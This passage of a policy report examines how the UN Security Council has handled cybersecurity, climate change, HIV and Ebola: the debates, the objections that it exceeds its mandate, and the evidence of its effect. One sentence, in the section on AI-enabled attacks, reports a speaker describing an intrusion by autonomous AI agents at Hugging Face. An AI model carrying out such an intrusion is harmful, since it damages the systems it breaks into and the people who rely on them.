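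The Council has no cyber investigators. It could order an inquiry under Article 34, or rely on the expert panels that monitor its sanctions. The panel on North Korea came close to filling this role. In its March 2024 report, it said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The proceeds had reportedly helped pay for the country's weapons programs. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal later that month, and its mandate ended on 30 April. Russia's stated reasons concerned the sanctions in general, but the veto also removed the Council's best source of independent findings on state hacking.

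Members also have to wait for good evidence before assigning blame. The Council did not wait after the Madrid train bombings in March 2004. It adopted a resolution the same day attributing them to the Basque group ETA, but Islamist militants had carried them out.

A permanent member can veto a text about a cyberattack even if there is solid proof of who was responsible. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on it under Chapter VI, but members have rarely applied this rule. A permanent member accused of a cyberattack can therefore expect to vote on any text about it.

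Attribution is less of an obstacle if the Council does not try to name a culprit. It can determine that there is a threat to the peace without doing so, as it did with Ebola, and it could ask all states not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council in 2021 that the difficulty of assigning responsibility could lead to "unintended armed responses and escalation". She regarded this as a reason for the Council to get involved.

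### Why Estonia could hold a formal debate

Estonia presided over the Council twice, in May 2020 and June 2021. During the first presidency, it held an Arria-formula meeting on "cyber stability". Russia boycotted it, complaining that Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States had just broken the custom that all members attend such meetings. *Statement by the Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN* (2020) includes the speech Russia would have given, in which it accused an "elite" minority of trying to regulate cyberspace by itself. Three months later, Russia did attend Indonesia's meeting on critical infrastructure and thanked the hosts for trying to contribute constructively, although its objections to a Council role had hardly changed.

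Estonia had unusual standing on cybersecurity. In spring 2007, after its government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for weeks. Estonian officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and nobody proved that the Russian government had ordered the attacks. Estonia then built expertise in cyber defense and made cybersecurity a priority in its campaign for a Council seat.

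For the formal debate, it prepared a cautious concept note, the UN Security Council's *Maintaining international peace and security in cyberspace* (2021). The note relied on norms for state behavior that all UN members had already agreed, through the General Assembly, to be guided by. It raised the question of how governments could improve compliance with them and proposed no new ones. It also listed earlier Council debates on climate change, pandemics, famine and piracy, which made cybersecurity look like the next in a series. The timing helped, because two groups working under the Assembly had reached consensus on cyber reports that spring.

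The note did not mention a resolution or statement for members to negotiate, so Russia only had to tolerate the meeting, as it had with Holbrooke's AIDS debate in 2000.

Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, chaired the Council's video meeting on 29 June. All fifteen members spoke, and 44 other states and three organizations sent written statements. The speeches are in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021).

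Kallas did not accuse any government. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, mentioned the hacking of the software company SolarWinds but did not say who was behind it, although the US government had publicly blamed Russian intelligence two months earlier. This restraint was probably deliberate. Estonia had made an accusation in a closed meeting in March 2020, but it used the open meeting in June 2021 to discuss rules. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, still objected to the Council's involvement, but he did not have to answer an accusation against Russia.

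### The General Assembly's cyber processes

Russia took information security to the General Assembly in 1998, long before anyone held a Council meeting on it. The Assembly has since used three kinds of body:

- Groups of Governmental Experts, small groups that began meeting in 2004. There were six, the last with 25 members. They drew up eleven voluntary norms, under which states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, should protect their own, and should respond when a state under attack asks for help.
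- The Open-ended Working Group, which any UN member could join. The Assembly created the first in December 2018, with Russia as a leading supporter, and a second ran from 2021 to 2025.
- The Global Mechanism, the permanent successor to these groups. It held an organizational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July.

*Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states in the new body discussed threats, norms, international law, ways of building confidence between governments, and help for countries with weak defenses. They also have smaller groups for particular topics, including emerging threats.

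### The case for keeping the subject there

Russia's Vassily Nebenzia argued in the 2021 debate that all states face the same threats, so "a narrow circle of technologically advanced States" should not be the ones to discuss them. He also argued that Council members were trying to reinterpret compromises that had taken years to negotiate. At Indonesia's meeting the year before, he had seen "no added value" in the Council going over the same issues (*Statement by Vassily Nebenzia, Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*).

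This reflects a disagreement about the use of force. Governments have accepted that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but Russia and China have resisted spelling out that this includes the right of self-defense. They fear that doing so would help justify military action or sanctions in response to a cyberattack. Nebenzia pointed out in 2020 that there was no agreed definition of an armed conflict in cyberspace, and no clear way to tell combatants from civilians. Russia would prefer a new binding treaty, and proposed one in 2023 with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela.

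China's position was milder. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said in the 2021 debate that rules should come from a UN process "with the equal participation of all" and urged caution in applying the law of armed conflict. He praised the Assembly's groups but did not say the Council should stay out.

Supporters of a Council role reply that writing rules and dealing with dangerous incidents are different jobs. Britain's minister, Tariq Ahmad, said the Council should respond to malicious cyber activity that threatens peace "just as it would to threats posed by conventional means". At the June 2024 debate, a group of states used the threat multiplier argument from the climate debates to claim a key role for the Council. Italy's UN mission published their statement as *Joint Statement on the Use of Information and Communications Technology* (2024).

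Russia has the stronger argument on rules. Estonia's concept note was less neutral than it looked, because it described existing international law as giving states "sufficient guidance", which Russia disputes. Russia's worry about force also has some basis, since Ahmad said in the same speech that Britain was developing cyber operations for its military and would use them in self-defense where necessary.

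But the Russian argument fails for incidents, because the Assembly's groups were set up to discuss rules and cooperation, not to decide whether a particular attack endangers peace. Russia also has an interest in keeping such cases away from the Council, since other members have accused it of carrying out some of the attacks. Still, a permanent forum in the Assembly makes it easier for Russia to say that the UN already has a place to discuss the subject.

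### From South Korea's debate to AI-enabled attacks

The United States held a formal meeting on technology and security in May 2022, and members discussed attacks on critical infrastructure informally a year later. South Korea, elected for 2024 and 2025, then followed Estonia in holding an informal meeting before a formal one. It hosted an Arria-formula meeting in April 2024 and, two months later, an open debate during its presidency. More than 60 states spoke at the April meeting, according to UNIDIR's *UN Security Council Arria Meeting on Cybersecurity* (2024).

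South Korea was more willing than Estonia to name an offender. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts gave South Korea a strong argument for Council action because they undermined the Council's own sanctions. At the April meeting, a week after vetoing the expert panel, Russia replied that the sanctions needed serious re-evaluation because cutting North Korea off from the financial system had pushed it into illicit ways of surviving. The Stimson Center's *UN Security Council Cyber Threats to International Security* describes this exchange.

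Before the June debate, South Korea circulated a concept note suggesting regular briefings from UN officials on cyber threats, according to Security Council Report. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, told the Council that it "must not bury its head in the sand", according to the United Nations summary. South Korea held the debate under the same umbrella item that Estonia had used, "Maintenance of international peace and security". It did not plan for an agreed text.

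The briefing that November was about ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The United States requested the meeting with France, Japan, Malta, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and they limited it to attacks on hospitals and other health services, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on Threats Posed by Ransomware Attacks against Hospitals* (2024). The head of the World Health Organization told members that such attacks could be "issues of life and death". An executive from Ascension, an American hospital group, said one attack had cost it about $130 million in response expenses and about $900 million in lost revenue.

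Although the subject was narrow, several delegates still asked whether the Council was the right forum, according to EMPHNET's *Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Sector Pose a Direct and Systemic Risk*. The Hindu (2024) reported that the United States also blamed Russia by name. Accusing a state over criminal attacks does not require proof that it ordered them. Thomas-Greenfield had explained the basis for such a charge in 2021, when she said that a state told of harmful activity coming from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it. Failure to do so is easier to show than control over the hackers, though the accuser still has to establish where they are and what the government knew.

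In September 2026 the Council did agree on some language about digital technology, but in a text on terrorism. A presidential statement marking 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001 expressed particular concern about terrorists' use of the internet and other communications technologies (Xinhua, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks*, 2026). Even so, the talks were reportedly tense, partly because of the new wording on technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). Like Ukraine's 2016 initiative, the statement avoided the subject of what governments do to each other. In October the Council also discussed cyberattacks on shipping in an open debate on maritime security.

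Governments have begun to discuss AI-enabled attacks in both places. At the Global Mechanism's July meeting, France and the Paris Peace Forum, a French organization that works on international cooperation, held a side event on AI in cyberspace. According to the transcript, the Paris Peace Forum's *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026), a Singaporean official said that attackers could now exploit some software flaws within days or hours instead of weeks. Another speaker described a recent intrusion by autonomous AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The organizers chose the Global Mechanism partly because most states had felt left out of a debate dominated by the leading AI powers. France had argued in 2021 that the Council should be able to keep the peace in cyberspace, but it evidently saw the Assembly as the better place to help countries strengthen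 their defenses.

The Council heard a similar warning on 24 November, in a debate on how new technology affects conflict resolution. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, said that hackers were turning newly discovered flaws into working attacks within 24 hours, according to The Avenue Mail's *India Warns UN of Cyber Threats and Tech Monopoly* (2026). This leaves leaders less time to check what has happened before they respond. In the Georgian case, the British government took almost four months to say publicly who was responsible.

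## Answering the objection that the Council is exceeding its role

Russia's case for keeping cybersecurity in the General Assembly is a recent version of an older complaint that the Council is taking over other UN bodies' work. Diplomats call this encroachment. Governments usually raise it together with several other objections, and a sponsor needs to answer each one separately. Reassurance about sanctions, for example, will not satisfy a government that thinks rich countries are avoiding their debts.

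### The protest letters of 2007

Two groups of developing countries set out most of these objections in the week before Britain's climate debate of 17 April 2007. One of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, complained in *Letter dated 12 April 2007 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Núñez Mordoche, 2007) of the Council's "continued and increasing encroachment" on the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and other organs.

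Four days later Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, wrote a letter on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, which had about 130 members. He argued that the Charter gives peace and security to the Council and economic and social development to the other two bodies. Climate change already had a binding treaty, the UNFCCC, in which governments had envisaged no role for the Council. He wrote that encroachment by the Council "compromises the rights of the general membership", since most states have no seat on it. Much of the letter is about the emission cuts, money and technology that rich countries owed. Akram closed by saying he hoped the debate would not create a precedent.

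The letters gave an impression of unity, but in the debate four members of the Group of 77 (Papua New Guinea, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands) wanted the Council to do more. The UN Security Council's *5663rd meeting* (2007) records the afternoon's speeches. Micronesia's delegate asked the Council to recognize formally that climate change was a threat within its mandate, and to remain seized of it. The Solomon Islands' delegate disputed the claim that other forums were handling the problem. He said the UN discussed climate change in a substantial way only every four or five years, "like a comet", and that no organ dealt with it all year round.

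African governments were divided too. Sudan's ambassador, speaking for the African Group, endorsed both letters. But the delegate from Ghana, then a Council member, described reports of cattle herders buying assault rifles to confront farmers, and said the Council should evaluate such risks from time to time.

### Whether another body's work excludes the Council

Egypt's delegate made the sharpest case against encroachment. He argued that the reasoning in the British concept paper would let the Council claim any subject, because everything the Assembly deals with has some effect on peace. Each month's president could then choose a theme "even if it lies totally beyond the Council's mandate".

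The legal reply is fairly strong. Nothing in the Charter bars the Council from taking up a subject that another organ is working on. The one formal bar, in Article 12, restricts the Assembly and not the Council. Other articles provide for cooperation between the organs. Security Council Report cites Article 65, for example, which allows the Economic and Social Council to supply the Security Council with information. The president of the Economic and Social Council has briefed the Security Council several times, including in November 2020. The International Court of Justice also observed, in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, that the Assembly and the Council increasingly dealt with the same matters in parallel.

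Egypt would still not know where the Council would stop, so sponsors need to state a limit. Congo's delegate said the Council should sound the alarm and leave norms and strategies to others. Switzerland's delegate, who did not accept that the debate was an encroachment, suggested examining environmental risks case by case. Either limit would keep the Council out of negotiations on emissions. Tuvalu's delegate wanted no such limit and asked the Council to treat environmental decline "as a security issue in itself", which was roughly what Egypt feared.

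### How far Article 39 stretches

India's ambassador, Nirupam Sen, told the Council that climate change was obviously not a threat under Article 39. He said turning "an uncertain long-term prospect" into a security threat amounted to an informal amendment of the Charter. A formal amendment needs ratification by two thirds of UN members, including the Council's five permanent members. Venezuela's delegate asked for "the strictest interpretation" of Article 39.

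The best-known ruling on Article 39 does little to support them. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The first person it tried, a Bosnian Serb named Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The trial judges held that they could not review the Council's decision. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* (1995), the appeals judges held that they could, because their own jurisdiction depended on that decision's validity, and then ruled against him.

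In the Tadić case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal found that the Council has very wide discretion to decide whether a threat exists. They described a "threat to the peace" as a more political concept than an "act of aggression". But they also found that, because a treaty created the Council, it must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. Once it has found a threat, it can choose among many measures. Article 41 only gives examples, so the Council could create a court even though the article does not mention one.

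The ruling supports adding a new subject less than it first appears to, because Yugoslavia was at war and the judges did not have to decide whether a drought or a virus could be a threat to the peace. No court has a general power to review the Council's findings, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1971 Namibia opinion that it had no such power over UN organs. In practice, the Council can make a finding under Article 39 if nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. Sen's objection is stronger as a political argument than as a legal one, but the 1992 summit statement on weapons proliferation counts against even the political argument.

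### Domestic affairs

Some governments rely on Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs. Venezuela, a major oil exporter, made a similar argument in 2007, when its delegate said that energy fell strictly under the sovereignty of states and that every country could set its own environmental policy. Russia also raised the issue of interference in internal affairs at the 2025 climate meeting.

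A debate or a request for a report is hardly an intervention. Governments can also turn a domestic matter into an international one by signing a treaty about it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that whether a matter is purely domestic depends on how international relations have developed. The sovereignty objection is therefore hard to reconcile with the argument that climate change belongs to the UNFCCC, though Venezuela's delegate made both. If a treaty already gives governments duties on emissions, emissions are not a purely domestic matter.

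The fear behind the objection is harder to answer, because Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement, and those are the measures governments fear most. The consent of affected countries has helped sponsors of resolutions more than legal argument has, as when the three countries worst hit by Ebola asked for the resolution on it.

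### Fifteen members deciding for 193 states

Sudan's ambassador, speaking for the African Group, cautioned against moving matters that concern all states to a body in which a few can make final decisions. Nassir Al-Nasser, the ambassador of Qatar, which was then on the Council, agreed that "imbalances in its power hierarchy" made the Council a poor place to deal with climate change. He suggested a joint meeting with the Economic and Social Council that would send its results to the Assembly. Venezuela's delegate thought that open debates on global subjects made things worse by creating the illusion that the Council was democratic.

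The usual reply is that every state agreed under Article 24, when it joined the UN, that the Council acts on its behalf. This is persuasive for emergencies, when somebody has to decide quickly, but less so when the Council writes general rules, as it did twice after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Acting under Chapter VII, it decided that all states must make it a crime to finance terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Earlier binding measures had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but these applied to all states and had no end date. Some of them came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force, so even states that had not ratified it had to follow parts of it.

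In April 2004, the Council adopted resolution 1540, which required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Pakistan was then on the Council, and its representative, Munir Akram, who would sign the Group of 77's letter three years later, told members that the Council could not legislate for the world. India, which had no seat, warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the Assembly. Akram still voted for the resolution, which states that the new duties do not alter states' rights and obligations under the existing weapons treaties.

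The Tadić judges wrote in 1995 that the UN had no legislature, meaning no body with formal power to enact laws that bind states directly. In these two resolutions the Council did something very close to legislating. The best defense is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a terrorist group needs only one country with weak laws. That argument is good where one careless government can endanger everyone else, but much weaker for climate change, because the largest emitters include permanent members, who could veto any rule that applied to them.

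Some small states preferred action by an unrepresentative Council to no action. Papua New Guinea's ambassador, Robert Aisi, called the Council "the paramount international forum available to us". But their preference does not make the Council more representative.

### The fear of sanctions or force

Sen rejected Article 39 and also ruled out measures under Article 41, which include sanctions. Russia's UN mission made a fuller version of the argument after its veto in 2021. According to Interfax's *Russia votes against draft UN resolution on climate* (2021), the mission said the sponsors wanted leverage in the Council to impose "a particular vision" of how governments should fulfil their climate commitments.

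The draft did not do this, but the fear had some basis. According to Inter Press Service, an ambassador speaking for small island states urged the Council in 2008 to consider mandatory caps on every country's emissions, with sanctions to encourage compliance. An opponent could reasonably ask whether a mild text was a first step toward such measures.

Sponsors can reply that a debate or a recommendation imposes nothing on states, and that sanctions would need a new resolution. The Council called Ebola a threat to the peace in 2014 but imposed no sanctions over it. Security Council Report considers it highly unlikely that the Council would sanction the countries most responsible for carbon emissions, because these include permanent members, which would resist.

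That last point reassures mainly the permanent members. Brazil, India and Venezuela have no veto, and the Council might sanction a weaker country over emissions even though it will never sanction the United States or China. Sponsors can leave Chapter VII out of a text and limit the text to places already on the Council's agenda, but they cannot stop a later Council from going further.

### What rich states owe elsewhere

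Egypt's delegate called the 2007 debate an attempt by developed countries "to shrug off their responsibilities". In the climate negotiations, developing countries had won the principle that those who had done most to cause the problem should do most to solve it. They feared the Council would treat climate change as a danger arising in poor and unstable countries, without discussing who had produced the emissions. India repeated the charge when it voted against the 2021 draft.

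Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, replied that the choice between the Council and other bodies was "not an either/or", according to the Council's record of the morning session. She quoted Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, who had called climate change an act of aggression by the rich against the poor. On that view, describing climate change as a security threat puts more pressure on large emitters. Mexico's delegate doubted that the Council should take preventive measures itself, but suggested that it could back the call for governments to meet their existing commitments. Barbados's delegate hoped the debate would push the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council to do more.

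Figures on climate finance support the objectors. Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Council in November 2025 that people in countries with severe conflicts had received $2 each in climate finance between 2014 and 2021. The figure for more stable countries was $162, according to the United Nations summary. For much of that period the Council was adding climate clauses to its texts on countries at war. This attention clearly did not close the gap, though it probably did not cause it either, because donors have their own reasons for avoiding war zones.

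Keeping climate change out of the Council does not make rich states pay either. At the same 2025 meeting, the American delegate argued for a narrower role for the Council and defended his country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

### Weak evidence

Brazil's delegate, Piragibe Tarragô, said in 2007 that conflicts should not be traced to a single cause, and that droughts and floods could ravage a country's economy without leading to violence. Sen doubted the economic models behind the worst forecasts. He argued that those scenarios were too uncertain for a useful discussion of the border disputes and migration that might follow from them.

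Some supporters made this objection easier to make. The Solomon Islands' delegate included earthquakes and tsunamis in his account of climate change, a few speeches after Australia's delegate pointed out that such disasters are unrelated to it.

Research since then has mostly supported Tarragô on causes, while finding that climate change can make existing conflicts worse. But Article 34 lets the Council investigate before it has proof. Norway's delegate took this approach in 2007, when he proposed that UN departments work to fill the gaps in knowledge. The gaps are still large. Security Council Report cites an assessment of a decade of research in which more than half of the review studies called for more work on the steps that lead from climate change to conflict.

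This reply justifies studies and reports, but not a threat determination or binding measures. A skeptical government can fairly ask for better evidence before the Council takes either of those steps.

### Interest as well as principle

Governments' views on the Council's mandate tend to fit their interests. Sudan's ambassador read out the African Group's statement after his government had spent months resisting a UN force in Darfur. Denmark's delegate cited Darfur the same afternoon as a reminder that climate-related shortages drive conflict. Qatar, a large gas exporter, complained that the British paper singled out fossil fuels. Egypt's delegate wanted the Council to leave climate change alone and focus on peace in the Middle East and nuclear disarmament.

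The United States is the clearest case. In 2007, under George W. Bush, its delegate listed American energy programs and said that the UNFCCC and "other venues with appropriate mandates" were dealing with climate change. Barack Obama's ambassador pressed hard for the 2011 statement, and the policy then reversed under Donald Trump, under Joe Biden and under Trump again. The policy changed four times in eighteen years, each time after the presidency changed party, while the Charter's provisions on the Council's powers stayed the same.

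| Episode | China | Russia | India | United States | African members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, 2000 | Silent in both debates; voted for the resolution | Silent in both debates; voted for the resolution | No seat | Sponsor | Namibia called the subject outside the Council's purview; all voted for the resolution |
| Ebola, 2014 | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored, after the Americans added "in Africa" | No seat | Drafted the resolution | Co-sponsored |
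| COVID-19, 2020–21 | First called it a health matter; voted for both resolutions | Voted for both resolutions | No seat in 2020; co-sponsored the vaccine resolution | Refused to name the World Health Organization in 2020; voted for both resolutions | South Africa questioned the link to peace; Tunisia co-drafted the 2020 text; all voted for both |
| Climate change, 2007–25 | Wanted no outcome in 2007; abstained in 2021; accepted case-by-case discussion in 2025 | Skeptical in 2007; vetoed the 2021 draft; opposed a role in 2025 | Objected from outside the Council in 2007; voted against in 2021 | Changed position four times | Divided in 2007; Niger co-drafted the 2021 text, and Kenya and Tunisia voted for it |
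| Cybersecurity, 2016–24 | Wanted rules from a process open to all states | Opposed a Council role | Spoke in the 2021 debate | Supported a role and helped convene meetings | Senegal co-hosted the first informal meeting |

China and Russia had doubts about several of these subjects, but they voted for texts on peacekeepers' health and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, neither of which concerned their own conduct. Russia has objected most firmly on cyberattacks, which other members directly accuse it of carrying out. India's objection is harder to explain by convenience alone, since it made much the same argument about climate change in 2007, when it had no Council seat, as in 2021, when it had one. But its interest in avoiding limits on its emissions had not changed much either.

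A self-interested objection can still be correct, so sponsors gain little by pointing out the motive. But knowing the motive helps them see which concession might work. Russia dropped its objection to the Ebola text after a two-word change, but such a small edit probably would not have changed its vote on climate change.

### Which concessions work

The easiest concession is to promise that a meeting will have no formal outcome. South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, took part in the Council's 2007 climate debate even though he said the subject was outside its mandate. He told the Council that his government attached "great importance" to Britain's assurance that there would be no outcome or summary.

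To get a written text adopted, sponsors have usually had to include language that defers to other bodies. The Council acknowledged the Assembly's role in its AIDS resolution and in its 2011 climate statement, and it protected existing treaties in resolution 1540. Sponsors give up little by including these clauses because they mostly restate the law. The clauses also give a government with doubts something to cite when it explains its vote at home.

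Narrowing the scope of the text has worked best. Members who would not discuss AIDS as a general threat voted for AIDS training for peacekeepers, and members who doubted that climate change belonged in the Council accepted a clause on Lake Chad. A narrow text answers the objection about evidence, because members can judge the evidence for one region. If the governments there support the text, that also answers the objection about sovereignty.

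Leaving new posts and bodies out of a proposal has had mixed results. Germany secured its 2011 statement without asking for a special representative, but dropping a similar post in 2021 did not win over any opponents.

No concession has dealt with the worry about precedent. During the 2007 climate debate, delegates from Panama, the Netherlands and Tuvalu cited the 2000 AIDS meeting to justify holding it. China asked for the debate to be an exception, with "neither outcome documents nor follow-up actions", but the Council adopted a statement on climate four years later. Akram's fear was well founded, and a government told that the next subject will be an exception has good reason to doubt it.

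Sponsors also cannot offer developing countries the money and technology those countries say they are owed, unless the sponsors are willing to pay for it themselves. They cannot change who sits on the Council or who has a veto, either. Sen ended his 2007 speech by asking for Council reform through Articles 108 and 109, the amendment procedure he accused the Council's members of bypassing. All five permanent members would have to ratify any such change.

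## Judging whether Council attention changed anything

Both sides in the argument over its mandate assumed the Council's attention would make a difference. Supporters expected it to save lives, and opponents expected it to divert money or enable coercion. The evidence for either expectation is patchy, and much of it comes from UN bodies reviewing their own work.

### Output, behavior and results

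Output is the easiest to measure and includes the Council's resolutions, statements and meetings, as well as the posts and reports it asks for. Behavior is what governments and UN missions then do, such as training soldiers or reopening a border. Results are changes in the problem itself, such as fewer infections, less fighting or fewer attacks.

A campaign can produce a lot of output and achieve little else. *On the Front Line* (2011), a review UNAIDS wrote with the UN's peacekeeping department, counted 186 reports from the Secretary-General to the Council between 2005 and 2011 that mentioned AIDS-related concerns. That count does not show whether any soldier avoided infection.

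Even when results improve, it is hard to credit the Council, because nobody can observe the same epidemic or war without its involvement. The Council also tends to take up a subject when it has become alarming, just as donors, armies and health ministries are stepping up their own efforts. Conditions may therefore improve after a resolution that had no effect.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing comparison by checking whether a change began before the vote, whether the people who changed course cited the Council, and whether similar changes happened where the Council had asked for nothing. UN reviews are also more believable when they report failures than when they report successes.

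### HIV among peacekeepers

The UN knew from the start that it had no baseline data for judging a peacekeeping mission's effect on HIV where it was deployed. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the head of peacekeeping, told the Council this in January 2001, as Aita reported. Many of the countries that sent or received troops could not collect such data.

At the same meeting, Holbrooke complained that the booklets given to peacekeepers were five years old, were hard to read and did not mention resolution 1308. He doubted that the UN was spending even $500,000 to protect its peacekeepers from HIV.

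The Council's influence is easiest to trace inside UN missions. Six months after the resolution, UNAIDS and the peacekeeping department signed an agreement on training, testing, treatment and condoms. The missions had four HIV advisers in 2000 and ten by 2005. By the end of 2009 they had nine senior advisers with 78 support staff, plus part-time contacts in smaller missions. The services grew too, according to UNAIDS:

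| Measure | 2005 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeepers who had received HIV training on arrival | 11% | 55% (2010) |
| Voluntary HIV tests on mission | 1,830 | More than 14,000 (2010) |
| Places offering tests | 2 | 13 (2009) |
| Condoms distributed per peacekeeper | 3 | 66.5 (2009) |

The 2005 column shows that five years after the Council asked for more training, about nine in ten peacekeepers still had not received this induction course, though some had been trained at home. Most of the growth came after the Council returned to the subject in 2005 and the peacekeeping department issued a formal policy on HIV units in 2007.

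In a 2007 survey of 849 peacekeepers in Haiti, training levels did not correlate with knowledge of HIV. About 29 percent had had sex while on leave, and 43 percent of those had not used a condom with their last partner.

Infection figures are much weaker evidence. In 2009, the reported share of peacekeepers with HIV ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 percent, depending on the mission. These figures do not give an overall rate, because many countries had excluded soldiers with HIV before deployment. The three biggest contributors of peacekeepers, Pakistan, Bangladesh and India, also had national HIV rates below 0.5 percent.

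*The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* cites unpublished data on Nigerian peacekeepers in Sierra Leone, whose HIV prevalence rose with length of duty, from 7 to 10 to 15 percent over three years. The pattern is worrying, but without a comparison group of similar soldiers who stayed at home, the data cannot show how much of the rise the deployment caused.

AIDS-related deaths among peacekeepers fell sharply after 2005, and by about 2007 missions were also sending fewer soldiers home because of HIV. UNAIDS attributes the fall in deaths partly to earlier diagnosis and repatriation, and suggests that compulsory testing before deployment reduced the number sent home. At least two contributing countries began such testing in 2006. The Council had encouraged voluntary testing, so some of the improvement probably came from a policy it had avoided endorsing.

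Two large funders also make the Council's effect harder to judge. PEPFAR, the American AIDS program launched in 2003, and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, both paid for HIV programs in national armies. American support enabled a fivefold increase in the number of military programs over the decade, and by 2011 more than 80 countries had them. In 2010 the Global Fund approved $58.8 million for uniformed services in 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Soldiers who learned about HIV at home through this funding later served as peacekeepers.

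The Council can therefore claim a fair share of the credit for services inside UN missions, less for what national armies did, and very little for the 5.2 million people who were receiving HIV treatment by then.

UNAIDS's *Progress report on the implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 1983* states that by 2016, 11 of 14 missions were providing the full standard package of awareness training, condoms, testing and emergency drugs after possible exposure. It also notes that nobody had set up a framework for monitoring the 2011 resolution. The report concludes that the services "appear to be working" because there is no evidence that HIV had significantly reduced any mission's effectiveness. This reasoning is weak because there would also be no such evidence if people had overestimated the danger in 2000, as later research suggests they did.

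### Ebola money and staff

The Ebola response grew very fast around the time of the Council's vote on 18 September 2014, but the largest early commitments came just before it. The United States announced on 16 September that it would deploy some 3,000 troops, and Britain promised 700 treatment beds for Sierra Leone on 17 September, so the vote cannot have caused either decision.

The Council meeting may have helped bring in other governments. President Barack Obama and Samantha Power, his ambassador to the UN, telephoned heads of state to ask for contributions, and the meeting gave those leaders a public occasion to announce them. Governments that had already decided to act probably used the Council to recruit others.

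More help did arrive afterward. *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* notes that China sent aid packages in April and August, while most other countries' staff and money came only after August and September. The United States eventually organized 15 treatment units with 1,700 beds, and China organized one with 100 beds. By the end of 2014, the US Congress had approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding, according to *Between Securitisation and Neglect*.

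Nobody has a reliable total for the money. *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* found two estimates of pledges between $2.6 billion and $3.8 billion, and a UN figure of more than $9 billion. These figures differ so much that a precise comparison of funding before and after one date in September would mean very little.

The case counts are firmer, though still incomplete. WHO had recorded more than 5,500 cases by the day of the vote and 28,638 cases and 11,316 deaths by March 2016, so about four in five cases came after the Council acted. But before the vote, cases had been doubling every 16 to 30 days, according to *Understanding Ebola*. Even if they had doubled only every 30 days, 5,500 cases would have become about 350,000 by March 2015, six months later. The actual total that month was a little over 24,000.

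*Ebola*, an article on whether the response was justified, reports an estimate by the American disease control agency that Liberia and Sierra Leone alone could see 550,000 to 1.4 million cases without further intervention. The gap between that forecast and the real total cannot all be credited to the international response, because people in West Africa also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the forecast did not allow for this. In Liberia new cases were already falling in October, before most of the American-built centers opened.

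### What the reviews found about UNMEER

Ban Ki-moon, not the Council, set up UNMEER, the UN's emergency Ebola mission, but the Council's alarm helped create the political conditions for it. The fullest official review is a report by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2016), which draws on 175 interviews, three round tables and visits to the affected countries. The International Peace Institute, an outside research organization, helped carry out the review.

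Officials from several UN agencies told the reviewers that raising money became easier once the mission existed. The review calls the mission's role in attracting money and staff "catalytic". It also praises the senior crisis managers in each capital, who gave governments a single person to deal with.

The mission did worst at organizing work in the field, where the review found it "markedly less effective". It recruited staff slowly and at first borrowed people and vehicles from the UN mission in Liberia. Its lists of available experts lacked some of the skills it needed, and some of the field managers it sent had too little experience. Its headquarters was in Accra, Ghana, because flights to the affected countries were restricted, which cut it off from the organizations doing the work. Aid groups complained that it did not consult them enough.

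It was more useful when it transported other people's resources. In November 2014 it flew in ambulances and a European laboratory for a campaign in and around Sierra Leone's capital. When Ebola reached Mali, it quickly moved equipment there from Liberia.

Other reviews reached a similar conclusion. An expert panel quoted by the United Nations found that UNMEER had brought in high-level political and financial support but was less successful at coordinating work in the affected countries. *The Ebola Outbreak* cites findings that coordination became harder while the mission was there. The Secretary-General's review still defends having such a mission, but a smaller one that relies more on existing UN offices.

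### Travel bans after resolution 2177

The Council's request to lift general travel restrictions is a better test, because governments either lifted them or kept them. For *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015 and wrote to embassies where a country's policy was unclear. They found usable information on 187 countries.

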